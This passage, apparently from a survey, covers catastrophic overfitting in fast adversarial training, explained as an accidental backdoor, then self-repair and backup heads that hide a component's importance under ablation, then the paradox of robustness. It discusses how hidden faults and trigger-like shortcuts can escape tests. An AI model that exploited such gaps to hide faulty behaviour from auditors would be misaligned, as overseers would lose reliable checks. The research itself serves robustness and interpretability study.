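### Single-step training and its collapse

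Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every batch of images requires several gradient calculations before the weights can change. Fast adversarial training replaces them with a single step. A common version, FGSM-RS, begins at a random perturbation $\delta_0$ and computes

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_0 + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_0, y)\big)\Big),$$

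where $\mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon$ cuts every entry back to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. Everything else works as in training with PGD.

For a while this works nearly as well as training with PGD. Then, often within a single pass through the data, robustness to PGD disappears while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. Wong, Rice and Kolter identified this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, in 2020. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 16/255. The "best" checkpoint is the saved copy with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD. FGSM-MEP is a variant that starts from earlier perturbations instead of a random one.

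| Training method and checkpoint | Unperturbed | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, best | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% | 12.63% |
| FGSM-RS, final | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-MEP, best | 30.83% | 25.69% | 23.09% | 18.78% |
| FGSM-MEP, final | 88.07% | 80.03% | 11.40% | 0.08% |

A developer who tracked only the training loss, the ordinary accuracy and the accuracy under FGSM would think training had suddenly started to go very well. Testing with PGD immediately reveals the collapse of FGSM-RS. With FGSM-MEP, accuracy is still 11.40 per cent under ten-step PGD, but it falls to 3.74 per cent under 50 steps and to almost zero under AutoAttack.

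Collapse also occurs on large photographs. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) cites results from de Jorge and colleagues for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on ImageNet with plain FGSM. At 4/255 the network kept 25.86 per cent accuracy under a strong PGD attack. At 6/255 it kept 0.08 per cent, although its accuracy on unperturbed images was slightly higher than at 4/255.

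### What the network learns instead

An FGSM perturbation contains information about the correct label because FGSM computes it from the loss for that label. In Zhao and colleagues' account, one pathway through the network learns to use the attack's pattern as a clue to the label, while another continues to classify the picture. When the picture and the pattern both indicate the right label, the network classifies FGSM images easily, sometimes more easily than unperturbed ones. PGD perturbations lack this clue, and the network has not learned to resist them. Zhao and colleagues compare this to a backdoor (also called a trojan), except that here the training procedure creates the trigger by accident.

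To test the idea, the researchers kept a running average of each class's perturbations and added a loss term that pushed new perturbations away from it. FGSM-RS no longer collapsed, and its final accuracy under ten-step PGD was 33.99 per cent. This suggests that patterns shared within a class contribute to the collapse.

Other measurements fit this explanation less well. The perturbations for different classes formed separate groups before the collapse and overlapping groups afterwards. Zhao and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that the new pathway dominates the gradient, but if the perturbations carried a strong clue to the class, one might expect the groups to stay apart. They also found that the clue made up only a small part of the perturbation in FGSM-MEP.

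Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute the collapse to the shape of the loss surface. FGSM relies on the loss rising steadily along its one long step. If the step always has the same length, training can lower the loss where the step lands but leave the region between that point and the original input unprotected. They trained a network with FGSM at 8/255 and then varied the step length. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, even though the perturbation was smaller. PGD finds such errors because it takes short steps and can stop partway.

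This account also provides an early warning. Teymourian and colleagues measure

$$\cos\Big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x'+\delta, y)\Big),$$

where $x'$ is the image with its random starting perturbation. The value is close to 1 if the gradient points the same way before and after the step, and falls if the surface bends between them. The training program computes almost everything needed anyway, so the check costs next to nothing. In one run, the value began to fall at about the 3,775th update, some 50 updates before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

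Mehouachi and Jabari focus on how many pixels the gradient depends on. For a gradient $g$ with $d$ entries, they compute

$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2, \qquad \cos\theta = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}_1}{d}},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the FGSM step. If $k$ entries are equally large and the rest are negligible, $\mathrm{PR}_1$ is about $k$. Suppose that only 30 of the 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image matter. FGSM still changes all 3,072 values by the full $\varepsilon$, and its step makes an angle of 84 degrees with the gradient. Nearly all of the perturbation then goes into pixels that hardly affect the loss near the image.

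In their experiments, $\mathrm{PR}_1$ dropped sharply as the collapse began. Training with $\ell_2$ perturbations, which follow the gradient exactly, did not collapse. When they tried norms between $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, values of $p$ such as 2 or 4 kept training stable but gave only 20 to 40 per cent accuracy under PGD, while values of 32 and above delayed the collapse without preventing it. These results are consistent with the explanation, but changing the norm also changes the strength of the attack. For a CIFAR-10 image, the longest perturbation under $\ell_4$ is only about an eighth as long as under $\ell_\infty$, so training may be stable only because the perturbations are smaller.

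The accounts can all be partly right. A network that detects the attack's pattern could well have a loss surface that bends sharply between the image and its perturbed version. The experiments don't show which change comes first, because each group prevented the collapse by targeting the cause it proposed. The warning 50 updates before the collapse shows that the surface bends early, but doesn't explain why.

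### Remedies and why a plain weight penalty failed

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse, but this gives up much of the accuracy that stable training would have reached. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the best FGSM-RS checkpoint had 26.01 per cent accuracy under PGD. The model trained with their most successful remedy had 36.21 per cent at the end of training and was also more accurate on unperturbed images.

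Random starts and added noise can delay or prevent the collapse at smaller perturbation sizes. Another method, GradAlign, penalises differences between the gradients at nearby points. At a perturbation size of 16/255, training with GradAlign still collapsed in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs, ending with 70.86 per cent accuracy on unperturbed images and 0 per cent under PGD.

They also tried to repair networks that had collapsed. One pass of ordinary training on unperturbed images, followed by more single-step training, restored accuracy under PGD to about 34 per cent in all three runs. But the repair doesn't remove the cause, and they warn that the collapse tends to return.

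Their most successful remedy came from comparing the weights of stable and collapsed networks. The collapsed ones contained outliers, weights far from the average size in their layer. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to the weights. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for outliers to the loss. Leaving out a tiny constant, it is

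$$\sum_{w} \exp\!\left(\frac{|w-\bar w|}{\bar w} - 10\right)|w-\bar w|,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average absolute value of the weights in the layer. If a weight's distance from $\bar w$ equals $\bar w$ itself, the exponential factor is about 0.0001, so the penalty is negligible. At twelve times that distance the factor is about 7.4. All three runs stayed stable.

A plain $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds up the squares of all the weights, did not stop the network from losing its robustness late in training. Zhao and colleagues give no reason, but the formulas suggest one. The penalty pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so a weight twelve times as large as another is pulled only twelve times as hard. A penalty strong enough to remove the outliers would also shrink weights that the network needs, while one mild enough for the ordinary weights may leave the outliers in place.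 Cutting outliers off at a fixed threshold helped somewhat, but training became unstable and robustness could collapse again at any point.

Results with the outlier penalty also lend some support to the comparison with backdoors. Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to "unlearnable" data, in which someone has added a pattern for each class so that networks learn the pattern instead of the picture. With patterns of up to 4/255, the penalty raised accuracy on clean images from 17.50 to 86.71 per cent. At 8/255, accuracy reached only 46.57 per cent. The researchers suggest that a network can learn strong patterns without unusual weights.

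### Where fast methods stand

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than 20 training methods using the same networks, data and schedule, with three seeds for each method. The table gives average CIFAR-10 results for some of them. "PGD training" uses several steps and averages the weights during training. The other methods are versions of single-step training.

| Method | Unperturbed | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
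|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 min |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 54.6% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| SSAT | 84.8% | 51.5% | 38.3% | 35 min |
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 47.2% | 32.5% | 49 min |

Under AutoAttack, the best fast methods come within about half a point of PGD training, in less than half the time. LIET works by removing label information during training, which is consistent with the idea that the network exploits such information. It beats PGD training under 50-step PGD but not under AutoAttack, so a comparison based on PGD alone would wrongly rank it higher. SSAT scores 13 points lower under AutoAttack than under 50-step PGD.

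For every method, Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on separate validation images. This is a sensible way to get a usable network, but it can hide a collapse later in the run.

It did not protect ELLE, which encourages the loss surface to be locally linear. ELLE's accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Pan and Yao do not list the individual runs, but these figures imply that two seeds scored about 47 per cent and one collapsed to about 3 per cent.

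The collapsed run must have scored much higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. Under 50-step PGD, the three runs averaged 47.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Among three values, none can be more than about 1.15 standard deviations from the average, so every run scored at least 37 per cent. In the collapsed run, AutoAttack therefore found errors that 50-step PGD missed on about a third of the test images.

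Methods that work on CIFAR-10 can fail on other datasets. NuAT, one of the best methods on CIFAR-10, averaged only 14.4 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.9 per cent for PGD training. Teymourian and colleagues tested several remedies, without retuning them, on PathMNIST, a dataset of small tissue images. Two established remedies, N-FGSM and AAER, ended with about 1.9 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. Their own method, which takes shorter steps where the loss surface curves, reached 35.5 per cent.

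Single-step training seems safer when the network starts out robust. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned an adversarially pretrained network for new tasks with plain FGSM. At 4/255 and 8/255 it did not collapse, and its accuracy under PGD averaged only 0.39 and 1.39 points, respectively, below that of PGD fine-tuning, which took four times as long. Training only the last layer remained stable even at 32/255, perhaps because the network could not change its features enough to exploit the attack. When they retrained all the weights, overfitting began at 12/255, and by 16/255 accuracy under PGD was 10 points lower than with PGD fine-tuning.

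## Backup components inside the network

Other components can compensate for an ablated one and make it look unimportant, just as gradient masking can make an attack fail. Several groups have measured this compensation in language models, but they disagree about whether the compensating components switch on after the ablation or were already active.

### Direct and total effects

A language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. A typical layer adds to it through an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part has several heads, each collecting a different kind of information from earlier tokens. The MLP part processes each token separately, using thousands of small units called neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

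Because the residual stream is a sum, the logit of the correct token is also a sum, apart from a final rescaling. Each component contributes one term, its direct effect. A component can also affect the logit indirectly, through later layers that use its output. The total effect of removing it is the change in the logit when all later layers recompute their outputs.

Suppose a small model has two layers. The table shows what each part adds to the correct token's logit.

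| | Input | Head in layer 1 | Layer 2 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Head removed, layer 2 held at its old output | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Head removed, layer 2 recomputed | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The head contributes 0.5 directly, but removing it costs only 0.2, because layer 2 now adds 0.3 more than before. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define this difference as self-repair:

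$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3,$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. One might expect a removal to cost at least as much as the direct effect, since later layers also lose an input they were using.

Layer 2 could have gained the 0.3 in two ways. A part that did nothing in the intact model may have started to contribute 0.3 once the head was removed, or a part that had been subtracting 0.3 in response to the head may have stopped. Both produce the same logits, so removing the head once cannot show which happened.

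### How much later layers restore

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual recall, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer's attention part with its output on other prompts. This method, called resample ablation, removes the relevant information while keeping the activations at realistic sizes.

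"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" describes an example in which removing the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more. The effect is named after the monster that grew new heads. The paper also reports that late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, but lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the token is missing. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

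The balance between the two reactions changed with depth. Compensation tracked direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92 per cent of the variance. At that layer, nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers subtracting less rather than from attention layers taking over.

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and tested only factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads and used ordinary text, including a million tokens of the training data of Pythia-1B, an open model. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. When the same head was removed, later components might restore almost none of the lost performance on one token and overcompensate on the next, so that the prediction improved. Rushing and Nanda concluded that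 self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

Because repair is incomplete, researchers can still use ablation to find important components. A few components matter far more than the rest, and most of these will stand out even if the measured damage is smaller than it should be. Rushing and Nanda warn that borderline components may still be misclassified.

### Repair by rescaling

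Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP part comes after them. The remaining candidate is normalisation, which divides the final residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it usually makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, and everything that remains becomes larger. For a head in the last layer, the change in the correct token's logit is

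$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2 per cent change in length offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss, without any other component responding to it. But rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can restore the model's confidence but cannot change which token ranks first.

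Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in Pythia-160M, using the 2 per cent of tokens to which it contributed most. The ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 for 91 per cent of these tokens under resample ablation, and for all of them when they set the head's output to zero. Across models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect in many layers. They call this figure directional because the fractions vary greatly and they capped each one between 0 and 100 per cent. They also describe it as up to about 30 per cent of the self-repair, which is a different quantity from the head's direct effect.

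Much of the remaining repair came from neurons that had been counteracting the head. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding $-0.7x$, the pair contributes $0.3x$. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the model loses only $0.3x$, which counts as a self-repair of $0.7x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, and a single one often made up for 10 per cent or more of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible for the repair varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

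### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case of self-repair involves completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out in 2022 how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, does this. Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads do more of the copying when those three are missing.

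Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the margin, defined as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 2.57 in the intact model. Removing the three main heads lowered it by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so a tester who relied on that sum would miss almost half of the joint damage.

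To find such backups, Gong and colleagues remove each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after removing a chosen set $S$ of main components. Let $z_M$ be the list of logits after removing the components in $M$, with $z_0$ for the intact model. The score of a candidate $u$ is

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

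The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits as its variance across tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over the prompts. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, and a backup scores high because removing it does more harm once the main heads are gone.

They also prove that tests on the intact model can be unable to find a backup. A toy model with three components shows how this can happen. Let their outputs be $s$, $b$ and $n$, all equal to 1 in the intact model, and let the logit be

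$$s + b\,(1-s) + 0 \cdot n.$$

The intact logit is 1. Removing $b$ or $n$ leaves it at 1, and the gradient with respect to each is zero, so these measures don't distinguish the backup $b$ from the irrelevant component $n$. Removing $s$ doesn't change the logit either, because $b$ takes over completely. Only removing both $s$ and $b$ lowers it to 0. The proof shows that fully dormant backups are possible, but the backups in GPT-2 small are not fully dormant, since they already contributed 0.57 to the margin.

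Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small by their score, which separated the eight known backups from the rest with an AUC of 0.941. The best intact-model method they tried reached 0.665. With only eight backups among 141 heads, a high AUC can still leave false alarms near the top of the ranking. Average precision, which would be 1 if the eight backups came first, was 0.557 for their score and 0.098 for that intact-model method.

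The result depended on removing the right heads. Among 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that came closest to doing similar damage at a similar depth gave an average AUC of only 0.40. In another experiment, removing the main heads while holding the eight backups at their intact outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57. The backups' reaction therefore preserves some of the model's performance.

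The method seems less dependable outside this example. The score correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on other groups of heads in GPT-2 small, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads it selected accounted for the model's behaviour better than adding random heads. In a stricter comparison with heads that play a similar role, the selected heads did better in five of the eight models. The researcher also has to supply the set $S$, so the method cannot find the backups of a main component that nobody has identified.

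It is less clear why backups exist. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer may reduce the error left by the layers before it. If an early head fails to copy the name, the sign that a name is needed stays in the residual stream, and a later head can respond to it. The backup heads copy names in other texts, which fits this idea, but some basic types of head don't seem to have backups. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for one of the main heads increased as GPT-2 small was fine-tuned on the name task. The paper suggests that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may be the cause, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it.

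### Compensation that was there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components already oppose the signal in the intact model. They think removing the signal stops this opposition rather than switching anything on.

A removal gives only one measurement, so they varied the signal gradually. Four models from different families, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single fact. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. If a core neuron has activation $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, the researchers set it to

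$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta, \qquad m = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x).$$

They call $\lambda$ the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal activation, at $\lambda = 0$ it carries no information about which statement is true, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the partner's activation.

They then measured how much each of 81 later "directions" contributed to the right verdict. A direction is a fixed pattern that part of the network adds to the residual stream, and many of the 81 are single neurons. To find the contribution $E_r$ of a direction $r$, they replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin between the right and wrong verdicts fell. They propose that within the normal range, from $\lambda = -1$ to $\lambda = 1$, the contribution follows a straight line, which they call the affine law:

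$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A direction is called a counterweight if its slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, which means its contribution grows as the core's signal weakens. It is called a relay if the slope is positive, which means it passes the signal on. The table gives the values on the fitted lines for four directions. A positive value means the direction supports the right verdict.

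| Direction | Normal signal ($\lambda = 1$) | No signal ($\lambda = 0$) | Reversed signal ($\lambda = -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen neuron, counterweight | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral neuron, counterweight | −0.79 | −0.39 | about 0 |
| Mistral attention direction, counterweight | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Qwen neuron, relay | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The Mistral neuron in the second row lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core carries no signal. A researcher who measured only the change would record a gain of 0.40 and might mistake the neuron for a backup.

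Ahmad and colleagues count 68 of the 81 directions as following the law, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. They counted any direction whose slope was reliably different from zero, however straight or curved its response. They tested the shape separately by using the fitted lines to predict the contributions at $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\lambda = -0.5$, which they had left out of the fit. In each model, the lines explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance at these doses. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements gave better predictions, so the true responses are slightly curved. Beyond $\lambda = -1$ the responses level off and the law no longer holds. The share of counterweights may be unusual, because the researchers picked directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood.

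The law may help explain why self-repair looks so noisy. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 on one statement and 2 on its partner, so that $m = 3$. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of −3 on the first statement, which strongly reverses the signal, and a dose of +3 on the second, which amplifies it. The size of the dose also varies from one pair of statements to the next.

Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling by normalisation could explain at most 4.5 per cent of the change in a direction's contribution in the three models where they checked it, far below the earlier figure of 30 per cent. This doesn't refute the earlier figure, because removing a component usually shortens the residual stream, whereas replacing an activation with another realistic value need not. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not carry over to removals. In GPT-2 small, where Gong and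 colleagues removed heads, the backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth in importance when normalisation could not change. Rescaling therefore seems to matter under removal, but it explains only a minority of the effect there.

### Observations that would separate the two accounts

The disagreement affects where hidden faults can be. A counterweight influences the output of the intact model, so a sensitive enough test on ordinary inputs could detect a faulty one. A fully dormant backup could be badly faulty without affecting any output until the main component fails.

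Several of the results above fit both accounts. Holding the compensating heads at their outputs from the intact network should prevent the repair whether those heads switch on or stop counteracting the main heads. Either kind of component should also react more when more of the main heads are missing, as Gong and colleagues observed.

The shape of the response is more informative. A backup that switches on should stay flat while the signal weakens and then rise at some threshold, while a standing counterweight should change steadily from the start. The nearly straight lines fit counterweights better, but each point is an average over hundreds of statements, and that average could also rise smoothly if each statement had its own threshold. Separate curves for individual statements would be the clearest evidence.

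Another test is to make the signal stronger than normal. A counterweight should then oppose it more strongly, while a dormant backup should stay at zero because it has no output to withdraw. Ahmad and colleagues did not test doses above 1. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, ran a similar test on whole layers. In five of seven model families, they found that a layer's output partly reverses that of the layer before it, on ordinary text in undamaged models. When they increased the earlier layer's output up to double its normal size, the next layer's opposition grew nearly linearly.

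This is good evidence that opposition exists before any removal. But when Patrawala and colleagues removed the earlier layer's output altogether, the next layer often pushed in the direction of the missing output. A component that only cancels some of its input would have produced no output. They warn that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that a separate mechanism may be responsible. They also found no such correction between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, the model family in which researchers first described backup heads.

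Another test is to remove the compensating part from the intact model. The output should improve if the part was opposing it, stay the same if the part was a dormant backup, and get slightly worse if the part was already helping a little. The eight backups in GPT-2 small seem closest to the last case, at least as a group, because their direct contribution was already positive.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the name task, varying the signal in two of the main heads. Of the ten later heads that the change could reach, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of the seven were known backups. Ahmad and colleagues take this as evidence that the backups were opposing the main heads all along. But a negative slope shows only that a head contributes more as the signal weakens. For example, the attention direction from Mistral in the table has a negative slope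 yet supports the right verdict at every dose. The steepest slope in GPT-2 small by far, −0.89, belonged to a head that earlier work had identified as suppressing the name the model is about to predict. The steepest among the backups was −0.13.

The evidence therefore suggests that most of the components tested so far respond gradually and that this response exists before the damage. It does not show that all of them oppose the right answer in the intact model. A head that contributes a little at first and more as the signal fades fits the affine law and can also reasonably be called a backup. Fully dormant backups may still exist elsewhere, since researchers have examined only a few tasks and mostly chose the components in advance.

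### Thirty disturbances without a changed prediction

In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) stress-tested Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, on the prompt "The capital of France is". Jeong disturbed ten components, the attention and MLP parts of five layers, each in three ways: setting its output to zero, doubling it, and replacing it with an average. None of the 30 disturbances changed the model's top prediction. Jeong concluded that no single component is a point of failure and that the model processes information redundantly.

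The intact model's top prediction, however, was "a", with a probability of 20.7 per cent, and even the largest disturbance only moved this to 24.7 per cent. Many sentences continue with "a", and predicting it requires no knowledge of France. The test shows that a common word remained the most likely continuation. It cannot show whether the model's knowledge of the capital survived, because the intact model didn't answer with the capital.

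Other evidence from the same study suggests that the top prediction leaves out much of what happens inside the model. Jeong changed "France" to "Poland" and then restored the original activations one component at a time. Restoring the MLP in a single late layer recovered about 77 per cent of the original result. The model was evidently processing information about the country, and some components mattered much more for this than others.

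The test also covered only ten of the 52 components of this kind in Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, and Jeong disturbed them one at a time. If two components back each other up, each can pass such a test even though the model would fail if it lost both. Checking all pairs would take 1,326 runs for each type of disturbance. This is feasible on a single prompt, but the number grows quickly for groups of three or more, so methods that start from a known set of main components are useful.

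When removing a component leaves the prediction unchanged, the component may be irrelevant to the prompt, later components may have compensated for its loss, or the leading token may have been so far ahead that the loss made no difference. The component's direct effect on the logit helps to distinguish these cases. If the direct effect is large but the logit hardly moves after the removal, something has compensated. If the direct effect is close to zero, the component may still be a dormant backup, which only removing it together with other components can reveal.

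Jeong repeated the test on a version of Gemma-2-2B that Google had trained to follow instructions. This version answered "Paris" with a probability of 20.2 per cent, and 8 of 24 disturbances changed that answer, usually to a formatting symbol. Jeong argues that the extra training created a new and fragile pathway for the fact. That is possible, but the two versions gave different answers, and "Paris" may be easier to disturb than "a". A fairer comparison would track the logit of "Paris" in both versions.

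Models that gave the right answer before instruction training provide a better comparison. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B answered "Paris" and failed under 4 of 24 disturbances, while its instruction-trained version failed under 2. Qwen2.5-3B failed under 3 both before and after instruction training. In each model, removing one component did far more damage than removing any other. This was the first MLP sublayer in Llama and the first attention sublayer in Qwen. Instruction training hardly changed the damage, and these components had no effective backup, like the few critical weights in other language models.

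## Whether protection lets the protected parts weaken

If later components can make up for the loss of an earlier one, they can also make up for a fault in it. According to Frank's paradox of robustness, such protection lets the protected components decay, and removing it later exposes the decay. If this happens in neural networks, robustness would create hidden faults as well as conceal existing ones.

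### Cheaper disks and less precise receptors

Frank's best example comes from computer storage. Small hard drives were once expensive, partly because manufacturers had to make them very reliable. If a drive failed, its owner lost the data. Keeping a full copy on a second drive prevents this, but it doubles the number of drives and slows the system down. Engineers therefore turned to the redundant array of inexpensive disks, or RAID, in which a small computer called a controller spreads the data over several drives with some duplication. When a drive fails, someone can replace it while the system keeps running, and the controller restores its contents from the other drives. Because a single failure now does little harm, designers choose cheap drives that fail fairly often. The array is reliable, but its owner could not safely store data on just one of those drives.

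Unlike engineers, evolution usually can't scrap a design and start again. Frank imagines a species that gains an extra defence against cancer. Its older defences, such as limits on cell division, then matter less, so mutations that weaken them can spread. If the species then lost the new defence, it would be worse off than its ancestors, which never had it.

Frank (2007), in *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*, works this out for a receptor, a protein that should respond to one kind of molecule and ignore others. Wrong molecules detach $1+\delta$ times as fast as the right one. The receptor waits for a time $\tau$ before it sends a signal, which gives the wrong molecules time to leave. If equal numbers of both attach, the ratio of false to correct signals is

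$$\frac{e^{-(1+\delta)\tau}}{e^{-\tau}} = e^{-\delta\tau}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the receptor's own precision and the delay $\tau$ is the protection. With $\tau = 1$, raising $\delta$ from 1 to 2 lowers the ratio from 0.37 to 0.14. With $\tau = 3$, the same improvement lowers it from 0.05 to 0.002, a reduction about a fifth as large. The model penalizes precision, so a longer delay makes increasing it less worthwhile. When Frank made false signals more harmful, receptors with a fixed delay evolved much higher precision than receptors whose delay could also increase.

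Frank gives two reasons for the decay. Protection makes components that use fewer resources good enough, and it lets harmful mutations accumulate. He expects the first to matter more in most cases, because mutation is a relatively weak force.

### Hidden variation in living things

In 1942 the biologist C. H. Waddington coined the term canalisation for the tendency of development to reach the same result despite small differences in genes or environment. A canalised population can carry genetic differences that have no visible effect, which biologists call cryptic genetic variation. Waddington later exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, and some of the adults lacked a wing vein. He bred from those flies, and eventually their descendants lacked the vein even without heat.

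*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* credits Rutherford and Lindquist with giving this idea a molecular basis. In 1998 they studied Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold into working shapes. Flies with impaired Hsp90 had abnormal wings, eyes, legs and other body parts, and the abnormalities depended on the flies' genetic background. After selective breeding, the traits persisted even in flies with normal Hsp90. This suggests the flies had carried the underlying genetic variants all along.

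Stress can have the same effect as impairing Hsp90. Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025) explain in *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal* that heat and other stresses damage many proteins at once. Hsp90 helps to stabilise the damaged proteins, which leaves less of it for the proteins it normally supports. The effects of many hidden genetic variants can then appear together, while the animal is already under stress.

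Sayed and colleagues blocked the production of Hsp90 in male flour beetles. Among the grandchildren, 32 of 757 adults had unusually small eyes, a trait never seen before in that population. The trait persisted in later generations with normal Hsp90. A drug that blocks Hsp90 produced the same trait, and the researchers traced it to the same region of the genome in both cases. This is evidence against the objection that impairing Hsp90 may cause new mutations by activating mobile pieces of DNA, because new mutations would be unlikely to arise in the same region both times.

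The hidden variant was not always a disadvantage. Under constant light, small-eyed pairs averaged 24.3 offspring, compared with 18.3 for normal-eyed pairs. However, most traits that appear in animals after Hsp90 inhibition are harmful.

These experiments show that variation can stay hidden while Hsp90 works, but they don't show that Hsp90 makes organisms more tolerant of new mutations. *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* (Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 94 lines of yeast. Earlier researchers had restarted each line 100 times, each time from one colony chosen at random, so natural selection had removed few of the new mutations. If Hsp90 generally hides the effects of mutations, blocking it should make the lines differ more in shape. But Hsp90 tended to enhance the effects of the new mutations. It tended to hide genetic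 differences only in natural populations, where selection had already removed many of the mutations with visible effects.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this filter can be. Suppose Hsp90 hides 100 of 1,000 new mutations, and selection removes 95 per cent of the 900 visible ones. Of the 145 mutations that survive, 100 are hidden. A biologist who examined only the survivors would conclude that Hsp90 hides most mutations, although it hides only one in ten new mutations.

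The same filtering could happen in neural networks even if no component decays. If developers repeatedly test a network and correct the failures they find, the remaining failures will mostly be ones their tests miss.

### Two paths under gradient descent

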